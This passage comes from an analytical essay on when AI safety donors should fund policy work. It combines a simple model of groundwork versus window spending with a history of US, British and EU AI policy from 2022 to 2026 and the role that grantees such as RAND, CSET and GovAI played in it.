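He conceded that Anthropic might fail, or that its employees might have to wait years to sell their shares or might fund other things. One commenter doubted that donations would suddenly become less effective, because the largest funders should already have moved money from years when it did less good to years when it did more. Another thought Anthropic's money would probably not help PauseAI. A donor who wants to fund a campaign like PauseAI therefore has less reason to hurry, since money for it may be just as scarce next year.

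The size of the inflow is uncertain too. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion held in July 2026, Berger estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors together had perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets, and thought they might spend about 10 per cent a year, or $40 billion. The political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that rich people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, which on the same assets would be $4 billion to $6 billion.

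Kaufman's reasoning also applies to the years before ChatGPT. A donor who expected public attention to bring in new money had good reason to give before the attention came. But the argument depends on how well a donor forecasts what other donors will do, and those who relied on FTX's promises in 2021 forecast badly.

### A model of groundwork and window spending

A simple model shows how early and late money might depend on each other. Let G be the money that donors spend on groundwork, W the money they spend during the window, and V the policy influence that results:

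V = √(G × W).

The formula assumes that each kind of spending makes the other more useful and that neither achieves anything alone. The numbers here are invented. If donors split a budget of 100 equally between groundwork and the window, V is √(50 × 50) = 50. If they spend 10 on groundwork and 90 in the window, V is √(10 × 90) = 30. If they save everything for the window, V is zero.

Investment growth doesn't change the best split. If money held for the window grows fivefold, every split produces √5 (about 2.2) times as much as before, so the equal split still does best and a plan with no groundwork still produces nothing.

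A single donor with one more dollar to give adds about ½√(G/W) by spending it in the window, or about ½√(W/G) by spending it earlier on groundwork. If others have spent 80 on groundwork and 20 is going into the window, the dollar adds 1.0 in the window and would have added 0.25 as groundwork. A donor who foresaw those figures would have done four times as much good by waiting. If the window was certain to open, this ratio is M1/M0 in the break-even rule for waiting, and in this model it always equals G/W.

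The groundwork was still necessary, since V would be zero without it. Both views can therefore be right, because early funding as a whole may have made the window usable even though the last dollar of it added little.

The donor who waits in this example isn't taking advantage of the others, because they all want the same result and the total rises when the next dollar goes to the window. But each donor has to guess what the rest will do. If all of them hold back because they expect others to pay for the groundwork, they reach the window with 100 units of money and achieve nothing. If late-arriving donors push window spending up to 320 while groundwork stays at 80, the figures reverse. An extra window dollar then adds 0.25, while an extra dollar of groundwork would have added 1.0, but it is too late to do the groundwork for that window.

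The results depend heavily on the assumed formula. The table compares the original with one that gives window spending more weight and one that assumes universities and government departments supply 10 units of groundwork whatever donors do.

| Donors' groundwork (G) | Window spending (W) | √(G × W) | G^0.2 × W^0.8 | √((G + 10) × W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| 10 | 90 | 30 | 58 | 42 |
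| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 32 |

If window spending gets more weight, the 10/90 split beats the equal one. If some groundwork is free, having every donor wait is still the worst of the three plans, but it no longer fails completely. If early and late money added together, so that V = G + W, the split wouldn't matter and any investment growth would favour waiting. All three formulas in the table also give donors' groundwork no value if no window opens, which undervalues research and training that people could use anyway.

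### Where the two views part

People on both sides could accept a model like this and still disagree about its inputs, such as how long the window lasted. If policymakers lost interest within a year or so, a donor who began paying for training in 2023 was too late. If policymakers stayed receptive for several years, people hired in 2023 could have been drafting bills and earning trust by 2025, so later funding could have paid for groundwork too.

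The case for early money also depends on whether the groundwork changed what governments did. Governments have their own experts, and some prominent scientists would have warned about AI without any grant. If officials would have adopted similar policies at about the same time without the funded groups, then those groups had little effect, even though they were well prepared.

The case for waiting depends on money having been scarce once attention arrived, because a donor's savings can achieve little if good groups already have all the money they can use. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reported that the funder could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main source of money. The funder was trying to recruit donors at the time. It attributed part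 of the difference to opportunities Good Ventures chose not to support, and part to policy groups that needed a wider range of funders.

The two sides also disagree about whether new groups could start fast enough. If a capable founder could build a respected advocacy group within a year, donors did not need to fund one in 2019. But if such groups usually took three or four years to gain access to legislators, donors who waited had to rely on organisations that others had built.

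It is also unclear whether late money could buy results. By the time AI had become a major political subject, supporters of regulation were no longer the only ones paying for advocacy. Berger and Oehlsen note that the industry's growing economic importance had produced a new, well-financed opposition to many AI safety efforts. Money that might have helped persuade an undecided legislator in 2023 could, a few years later, only offset opponents' spending.

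## How long policymakers stayed receptive, 2022 to 2026

Both views about timing depend on how long politicians stayed willing to act. Four years after ChatGPT's release, legislators were still holding hearings on AI and introducing bills about it. Their willingness to impose duties on the companies building the most advanced systems was much less steady, rising in 2023 and weakening in 2024. In 2025 the White House turned against such rules while a few states adopted them, and in 2026 the pressure returned to Congress.

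### What the counts measure

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes some of the most complete yearly figures. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022 and 131 in 2023. The table combines figures from that report and HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
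| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 131 | – | 102 |
| AI bills introduced in Congress | 171 | 221 | – |
| US federal regulations on AI | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| AI laws passed by US states | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| Legislative sessions mentioning AI, 75 countries and territories | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |

Members of Congress introduced 221 AI bills in 2024, almost three times as many as in 2022, so interest still seemed to be growing. But Congress passed only four of them.

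State legislatures passed a larger share of their AI bills, enacting 99 of 634 in 2024 and 144 of 1,208 in 2025, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The number of bills nearly doubled, while the number of laws rose by 45 per cent. The lower passage rate in 2025 isn't a sign of unusual resistance to AI laws, since on average fewer than 15 per cent of all state bills become law, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*.

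Many of the new laws place no specific duties on AI companies. Of the 144 that states enacted in 2025, 67 dealt with particular misuses of AI, especially deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Another 22 applied only to government's own use of AI, and 27 contained no mandates. Only 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, and most of those were narrow. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) found such duties in 33 of 276 state laws enacted between 2023 and 2025, and those 33 came from just 12 states. Hayden was disputing the White House's claim that states had created a dangerous patchwork of rules, so he had a reason to stress how few laws bind companies, but MultiState's figures for 2025 are consistent with his.

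The totals also vary by source. For 2025, MultiState counted 144 state laws, Stanford HAI 150, and New York University's Center on Technology Policy 159. Stanford HAI includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". It also changed its method for national laws between editions, so its total for the US federal government fell from 27 laws through 2024 to 25 through 2025, although Congress had repealed no laws that would explain the drop.

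In some places, AI legislation was already rising before ChatGPT. The countries covered by Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index passed a record number of AI laws in 2022, and nearly all of that year came before ChatGPT's release. They passed 30 in 2023 and 40 in 2024. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act, the most ambitious of these laws, in 2021.

*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state policy, found that 31 states had asked committees to examine AI and that 18 of the committees had published reports. A committee gives outside experts a slower, more predictable chance to influence policy than a crisis does, which suits a group that needs a year to prepare. However, its recommendations may never become law. North Carolina's AI council released a roadmap in July 2026 that gave every recommendation an owner and a date, but *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues,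 2026) found that residents still had no AI-specific right to challenge a decision that the state had made with AI.

### 2023: eleven months to the executive order

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. AI researchers and company executives signed it, and journalists began to write about human extinction. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer held a series of meetings with experts and executives called the AI Insight Forums, and proposed the SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of principles for legislation. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. Britain held its AI safety summit two days later.

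A donor who started looking for a group to fund when ChatGPT came out, and who needed a year to choose the group, fund it and let it hire, would have had it ready on 30 November 2023. Biden had signed his executive order on AI a month earlier. New money was therefore useful for 2023's main decisions in Washington and London mainly if it went to people who were already working on the subject.

The same donor had more time in the states. Most state legislatures finish their sessions by July, so they had little chance to respond to ChatGPT in 2023. States passed 49 AI laws that year and 131 in 2024. A group that was ready in December 2023 could have worked on the 2024 bills from the start of the sessions.

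Public attention in 2023 was only partly about catastrophe. In the Swedish opinion pieces that Bruinsma and colleagues collected, writers put more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, meaning concrete problems that AI was causing or might soon cause. Sweden may not be typical, but a donor who took every newspaper article about AI as a sign of support for controls on the most powerful systems would have overestimated that support.

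### 2024: more bills and organised opposition

Despite rapid progress in AI, Open Philanthropy's chief executive saw "less policy appetite for AI safety and security than 2023" by the end of 2024 (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). The Senate's forums had led to no meaningful legislation that year. California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test the most advanced models for safety before release and allowed the state's attorney general to sue over harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that its standards were excessive.

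Berger's account can be right even though almost every measure in the table rose in 2024, because the counts cover everything from deepfakes to university course budgets, while Berger was writing about rules meant to prevent severe harm. Legislators became more active on AI in general but warier of the rules that safety advocates most wanted.

The advocates' early success had also provoked organised opposition. Berger said the lobby against AI safety regulation had become more explicit, better organised and more vocal. He hadn't predicted opposition on that scale. He thought some of it was easy to explain: companies and governments had more money and strategic advantage at stake in AI, and the public had heard a lot about danger without seeing any large disaster.

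He was less sure whether safety advocates had brought some of the opposition on themselves by overreaching, and whether they could have prepared better for a hostile debate. The first version of California's bill had mobilised at least some thoughtful and influential opponents, and he thought advocates had suffered from the resistance of open-source AI supporters, who want developers to release their models for anyone to use and modify. If advocates could have avoided some of this opposition or prepared better for it, part of the groundwork missing in 2023 was political experience, which a field made up largely of researchers may have lacked.

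The starting date mattered a great deal for donors who needed a year to build a group. A donor who began at the end of 2022 had a group ready for the whole of the 2024 debate in California. One who began at the end of 2023, perhaps encouraged by the executive order and the summit, had a group ready just after Newsom's veto and Donald Trump's victory in the presidential election.

Donors disappointed by politics could have moved money set aside for policy to technical safety research. Berger thought this research had become more fruitful during 2024 because researchers could now test long-predicted dangers on capable models. Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical research projects that year, and he later thought it should have expanded this work sooner.

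### 2025: the federal reversal and the states

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order on AI and replaced it with one intended to remove barriers to AI development. In February, France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third of the international meetings that Britain had begun. Berger observed that France sidelined discussion of safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, which 60 countries endorsed. Less than three months earlier, the US government had hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and become its first chair.

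Stanford HAI's count of federal AI regulations barely changed during this reversal, from 59 in 2024 to 58 in 2025, but it includes orders that remove restrictions as well as orders that impose them. The witness figures are more informative. People from companies made up 27 per cent of witnesses at AI hearings in the Congress of 2023–24 and 37 per cent in 2025. Academics fell from 25 to 15 per cent over the same period. The category that includes nonprofits grew from 33 to 38 per cent, so advocates were still taking part in the hearings, though they faced more industry witnesses. The university researchers whom early donors had supported were less prominent.

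Meanwhile, policymaking shifted to the states. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York enacted a similar law at the end of the year. A donor who responded to the 2024 veto by building a group in California had almost a year before the next bill reached the governor, although legislators would have settled much of the text before then.

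Federal politicians tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Some Republican senators proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a spending bill on 1 July. A second attempt at preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law or order, failed in December, when congressional leaders kept it out of the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting rules. Advocates with allies in state capitals now had to defend existing laws in Washington as well as campaign for new ones.

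### 2026: pressure without a federal law

States kept passing AI laws in 2026, but slightly more slowly than the year before. They had enacted 109 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). The number of states that had passed any fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Babwah Brennen, who directs the New York University centre, thinks federal pressure may have contributed, but he found no simple pattern to confirm it. Republican and Democratic states were about equally likely to have acted, and some states that had yet to act, including California, were still in session.

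The subjects of state AI laws changed too. Trump's order had exempted child safety and data centres. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, up from two in 2025. They also passed 28 laws on data centres, many of which gave states more control over construction, water use or electricity costs. Only Illinois looked likely to enact a new safety law for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Its bill required yearly audits by outside organisations. State lawmakers would still listen to advocates of safety rules, but they were finding it easier to agree on other problems.

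In Congress, a bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill on 4 June. It would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to explain publicly how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day. In return, the bill would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, including parts of California's.

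The draft divided people who wanted regulation. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it turned a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. Trahan's office replied that the federal government could apply the main state safety requirements better, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. A donor could reasonably have paid to oppose the bill or to improve it, so the worry about backing the wrong policy remained three years after the Senate's forums.

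By September, the AI industry's warnings about its own latest models had made the subject urgent. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported that lawmakers were more broadly willing to regulate AI development. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed safeguards.

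The Republican leaders were unconvinced. Trump called the issue a "hoax", and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported. No bill had enough support to advance. Besides the Obernolte–Trahan measure, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme for advanced AI, and two House members proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for powerful models. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the midterm elections "essentially shut". In Kingdon's terms, the obstacle was the politics stream. People saw a problem and had drafted solutions, but those in power did not want to adopt them.

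The November elections removed part of that obstacle by giving Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Within days, lawmakers and aides were describing plans for many bills on AI and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). In his campaign to replace Schumer as leader of the Senate's Democrats, Chris Van Hollen promised compulsory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and legal liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The party was still interested in AI in early December, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) showed.

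Passing a law will still be hard. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) points out that a president who favours light regulation could veto any bill. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that also favours light regulation, but the Senate numbers support his point. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, thought his party could hold as many as 56 of the 100 seats. It would then need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican votes if every senator voted, as well as two-thirds of the House.

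Existing groups can start work when Congress meets in January. If a donor responds to the election by building a new group, and that takes a year, the group will have about fourteen months of the two-year Congress left, most of them during a presidential campaign. That is more usable time than a similar donor had for the federal decisions of 2023, but members will already have introduced their main bills and chosen whom to consult.

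### Which measures lasted

Several early achievements were short-lived. Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months. In 2024 his administration told federal agencies to notify people when AI affected decisions about them and to let them opt out. The Trump administration dropped both requirements in April 2025. It kept the requirement to offer appeals and human oversight, and a December 2020 rule that agencies list the AI systems they use.

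Colorado's experience suggests that passing a law doesn't end the argument over it. In May 2024 the state adopted a broad act against discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring, housing and medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to rework it. They failed to agree on changes in 2025 and postponed the law until 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a much weaker version, so companies never had to comply with the original. A donor who treated the 2024 signing as final would have missed two years in which supporters still needed money to defend the law.

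The EU's AI Act has lasted longer. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect that August. The EU amended the act in 2026. California's SB 53 was also still law in mid-2026, though the Obernolte–Trahan draft would absorb it into federal law.

Some of the new offices also survived, as Peters and Hogwood's history of American agencies would suggest. The Trump administration kept Biden's AI safety institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A spending package in January 2026 offered it up to $10 million and set aside at least $55 million for related government research on measuring AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The new name signalled a change of priorities, so the office's original purpose may not have survived intact. But its survival left advocates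 with officials to talk to and experts inside government.

These cases are too few to support a firm rule, but they suggest that a president can easily undo an order, that a broad law is vulnerable before companies have adapted to it, and that offices and record-keeping duties attract less opposition. Donors could therefore help obtain a measure with money spent in 2023 and help defend it with money kept for 2025.

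### One window or several

By Kingdon's definition, several windows opened after ChatGPT, in different places and for different policies. The White House was receptive to safety rules in 2023 and 2024. California's legislature passed bills to regulate advanced models in 2024 and 2025, but the governor signed only the second. The problem was on the agenda in Congress throughout, but Congress passed no major safety law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list up to August 2026, includes only one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes.

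The pressure in 2026 also had newer causes than ChatGPT. A letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published on 19 November began with young people who can't find first jobs, families worried about energy bills, and farmers worried that data centres will drain their water, and then turned to experts' warnings of a catastrophe. Van Hollen cited recent cyber disruptions and fears of AI hacking. The two periods are connected, because ChatGPT's commercial success helped start the investment boom that built the data centres, but people in 2026 were reacting to events that a donor in 2022 could not have scheduled.

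Nobody seems to have measured how much each cause contributed to the new pressure, but the policies in Hickenlooper's letter are a clue to how they combine. He proposed outside evaluation of AI systems, measures against cyberattacks and biological threats, and perhaps a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Everyday complaints had made AI a priority for voters, and safety specialists had proposals that a politician could offer in response, even though none of these would lower an electricity bill. If that continues, a donor who paid for those proposals benefits from anger about data centres without having paid to arouse it.

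Policymakers' receptiveness may not continue, because legislators can also answer complaints about data centres directly, as they did with the 28 data-centre laws of early 2026. In late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly have passed before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). Politicians who have dealt with those costs may feel little need to regulate frontier models as well.

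Repeated openings strengthen the case for waiting in one respect. If each year independently had a 40 per cent chance of bringing a usable window (an invented figure), a donor who could wait through three years would have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one. In practice the years weren't independent. The opponents who organised in 2024 were still there in 2026, and so were the officials, draft bills and state laws that earlier campaigns had left behind. A donor who skipped the first opening could still find another, with more allies and ready-made proposals to support but a much stronger opposition to overcome.

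## What groups funded before ChatGPT contributed to the first policies

Governments made their first major decisions about advanced AI within about a year of ChatGPT's release, so any influence AI safety donors had on those decisions came mostly through people and organisations already at work. Four results from 2023 help show how much these people and organisations contributed: President Biden's executive order, Britain's AI Safety Summit and the institute that followed it, the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and a public statement about the risk of extinction.

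It is much easier to show that a group took part than that it changed the outcome. The best evidence is official documents and decision-makers' accounts, followed by press reports, then funders' claims about their own grants. Press reports rank second because journalists can uncover what officials would rather not discuss, but often depend on unnamed sources with their own motives.

### RAND and the executive order

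In section 4 of his order (Federal Register, 2023), Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training of their most powerful models. Companies also had to describe how they protected each model's weights (the learned numbers needed to copy it) and give the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until the department wrote its own definition, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

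Six weeks earlier, a Senate subcommittee had heard a similar plan from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, a nonprofit that does much of its research for the US government. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) made six proposals, one of which used the same figure of 10^26 operations. The table lists them beside the closest parts of the order.

| Alstott's proposal | Closest provision in section 4 |
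|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners report the location and capacity of clusters; Commerce proposes rules making cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models |
| Developers protect models above 10^26 operations from theft | Developers above the same threshold report what protection they have |
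| Independent assessors review frontier models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests |
| Companies and government share safety problems in a "safe harbor" | No close match |
| Gene-synthesis suppliers check their customers | A federal framework encourages suppliers to screen customers |
| Suppliers check longer genetic sequences for danger | The same framework encourages suppliers to screen sequences |

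Senator Ted Cruz, a critic of the order, later wrote that it captured all six proposals. The order covered most of their subjects but usually required less. Alstott wanted reviews like those the Federal Aviation Administration carries out before rocket launches, and his plan allowed for stopping the release of a model that failed. Biden's order only required developers to tell the government what their tests had found. Its threshold for clusters was also looser, at a theoretical 10^20 operations a second. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of the time, performs roughly 10^15 a second at a precision commonly used for training, so a company would have needed about 100,000 of them in one data centre (fewer at lower precision), compared with the 10,000 advanced chips in Alstott's example.

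A recommendation on the same subject as the executive order is weak evidence of influence. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, his March 2023 testimony, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, urged the government to require watermarks on AI-generated content. The order also promoted watermarks, but Biden had his own reason to want them, because aides had shown him fake images of himself and his dog. The figure of 10^26, which appeared in both Alstott's testimony and the order, is harder to explain as coincidence. But the White House had been holding meetings on AI for months when Alstott testified, and he used to work there, so he may have supplied the number or repeated one that officials had already chosen.

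There is better evidence that RAND helped with the drafting. In September 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding documents. His letter (Cruz 2024) summarises a Politico article from December 2023. Matheny acknowledged days before the signing that RAND was helping the White House with the order. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions, but Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied long written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular.

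Cruz is a hostile source. He portrayed the order as a plan to censor Americans, and he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. But RAND confirmed that it had contributed. The two sides disagree about how much, and neither account shows what the White House would have written without the drafts.

### When donors paid for that expertise

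RAND received much of the money for its AI work after ChatGPT. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million that October, the month of the order. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend both. He spent the first on a technology policy training programme and a research fund, and the second on a wider range of work, including a centre for the study of China.

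A donor who had waited could have made the April gift. It isn't clear whether that money paid for any work on the order, and the October gift almost certainly came too late to affect it. Matheny also had some of the relevant ideas before either gift. In his March testimony, he suggested tracking where advanced computing hardware went and what people used it for.

RAND could act quickly because it employed people who understood both AI and the federal government. Taxpayers had paid for much of their experience, since Matheny and Alstott had both worked at the White House and at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Philanthropy contributed most clearly through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Matheny was the founding director. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy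 between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with the administration's AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government. Open Philanthropy had helped fund CSET, but it did not pay for Buchanan's time in office, because Georgetown continued to pay his salary and the government reimbursed Georgetown every month.

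Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on advanced chip exports to China. The administration announced the first of these in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. CSET's funding may therefore have had one of its largest effects before the public surge of interest in AI. A donor who waited to give until politicians cared about chatbots would have missed that opportunity.

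Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper, whose article was otherwise critical, also noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. If that was true of Buchanan, he would have held much the same views without CSET, and he might still have reached the White House. But without the center, the government would probably have had fewer people to choose from who had spent years on AI and national security. It is impossible to say how many fewer, and the last $10 million of the $97 million may have added very little.

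### What the White House would have done anyway

Biden would almost certainly have issued an order on AI without any help from safety donors. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that he had told his staff they could not "move at a normal government pace". His cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, as did his science advisers. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that examples of voice cloning had alarmed Biden. Biden also thought the government had acted too late on social media. The article doesn't mention RAND or the Horizon Institute, which places technology specialists in government. This is only weak evidence that neither helped, since officials seldom say publicly who helped them write something, but the motives they described are enough to explain why Biden acted.

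ChatGPT did contribute to those motives. KTVZ carried an account of a meeting where Biden watched the chatbot write lyrics in the style of Bruce Springsteen. He made clear to his aides that AI was a top priority, though it had already been one in the West Wing for weeks.

Others have also been credited with shaping the order. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, quoted aides who credited the former president. According to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months*, Biden asked for Obama's help in June, and Obama then joined conversations with Reed and the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients. These accounts are compatible with RAND's involvement. People close to a prominent policy tend to remember their own side's part in it.

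Officials had also begun their own work on AI policy before ChatGPT. In 2020 Congress ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing AI risks, and MeriTalk reported that the agency was due to release it in January 2023. Brookings traces the Biden administration's approach to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022, which covered issues such as biased algorithms, privacy and people's right to human oversight. The two efforts were not fully consistent, and leaders of two House committees complained in January 2023 that the Blueprint conflicted with other federal guidance on AI. Biden's executive order later directed agencies to build NIST's framework into their guidance for critical infrastructure.

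Labour and civil rights groups, which had done their own earlier groundwork, pressed the White House to deal with present harms. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the AI ethics movement, which focuses on problems such as discrimination and surveillance, won unusual attention from policymakers for such a young field. An order written without RAND would still have covered these subjects at length.

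Section 4 was different because it needed more than a president's decision to monitor powerful AI systems. Someone also had to define which systems counted, in terms that a company's lawyers could apply. Federal officials could have worked that out themselves, perhaps starting from the safety commitments that AI companies had given the White House earlier in 2023, but they would probably have taken longer or written something vaguer. A three-month delay would have reduced the order's time in force by about a fifth.

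The reporting rule had little visible effect while it lasted. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) approved of the order's use of computing power as a signal that a model deserved closer attention. But it found that as of July 2024 nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. One model had probably crossed the lower threshold for biological data. The idea has outlasted the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some tasks in a 2026 executive order resemble those in Biden's, though the newer order relies on voluntary oversight of advanced models.

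### The Horizon fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI, and his three main allies on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

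This was remarkable access for a young programme. Donors had paid for people with technical knowledge, and within a year of ChatGPT's release the senators who most needed them had taken them on. A group founded in the spring of 2023 could hardly have gained the same access.

However, this access did not produce a law, as Blumenthal's licensing plan did not pass. Lazzaro's account lists where the fellows worked but does not identify a bill or clause that any of them changed. Other fellows worked in the departments of defence, state and homeland security, where they may have helped carry out the executive order. Senators might also have drafted worse bills without the fellows. On the evidence of 2023, though, the fellowships placed people in the right offices at a time when Congress was not ready to legislate.

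Some other early grants were slow to produce anything policymakers could use. Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities, a think tank with links to effective altruism, $2.7 million in 2022 to study AI governance. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported in October 2023 that Rethink Priorities was funding a new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The institute had begun publishing in late September, about five weeks before Biden signed his order. That left little time to inform the first big decision, though its research could still help with later ones.

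### Britain's summit and safety institute

Two British groups, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had prepared for something like the summit. GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy. The Centre, a London think tank that advises the government on extreme risks, had urged ministers in 2021 to bring more technical AI expertise into the civil service.

GovAI's most visible contribution to the debate was *Frontier AI Regulation*, a set of proposals published in July 2023, four months before the summit. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI, and its many co-authors included a researcher from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and several people at AI companies. The paper considered licences for the most dangerous activities at two stages. A company might need one before releasing a new model widely, and also one before development, because someone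 could steal or leak the model before its release. The paper warned that licensing the AI systems available at the time could burden developers far more than the risks justified.

Ministers adopted the paper's term "frontier AI", and it became the subject of the summit, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration about the risks of such AI. But Britain did not introduce licences, the paper's strongest proposal.

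The British government had plenty of reasons of its own to hold a summit, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, did not need a think tank to bring AI to his attention. One of the world's leading AI companies was based in London, and he wanted Britain to be a centre for AI safety, which would give the country an international role without matching American spending. His government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023. In May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and on 7 June he announced the summit. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November.

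The argument that earlier funding helped is stronger for the institute than for the summit. The institute needed staff who understood AI models in order to test them, and such people were scarce. Jade Leung, who had led research at GovAI and later worked at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. Someone else could have filled the post, but every frontier company was hiring from the same small group. The institute would probably have started more slowly if donors had not spent years enlarging that group. Berger told Smith in 2026 that government safety institutes had struggled to keep the staff they hired.

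Berger, speaking for the funder, credits grantees with a part in the summit but names none of them, so the claim is weak evidence. The staff and the published proposals are better evidence. They suggest that Britain would probably have held some kind of summit without these groups, but with a less developed agenda and fewer qualified people to follow it up.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

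The European case has the longest history before ChatGPT. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their intended use. A system for choosing job applicants would face strict rules, for example, and a spam filter almost none. This approach was hard to apply to a model that can do both. Its developer might escape responsibility by saying it had no particular use in mind, while a small company that built a product on the model would have to answer for faults it could not see.

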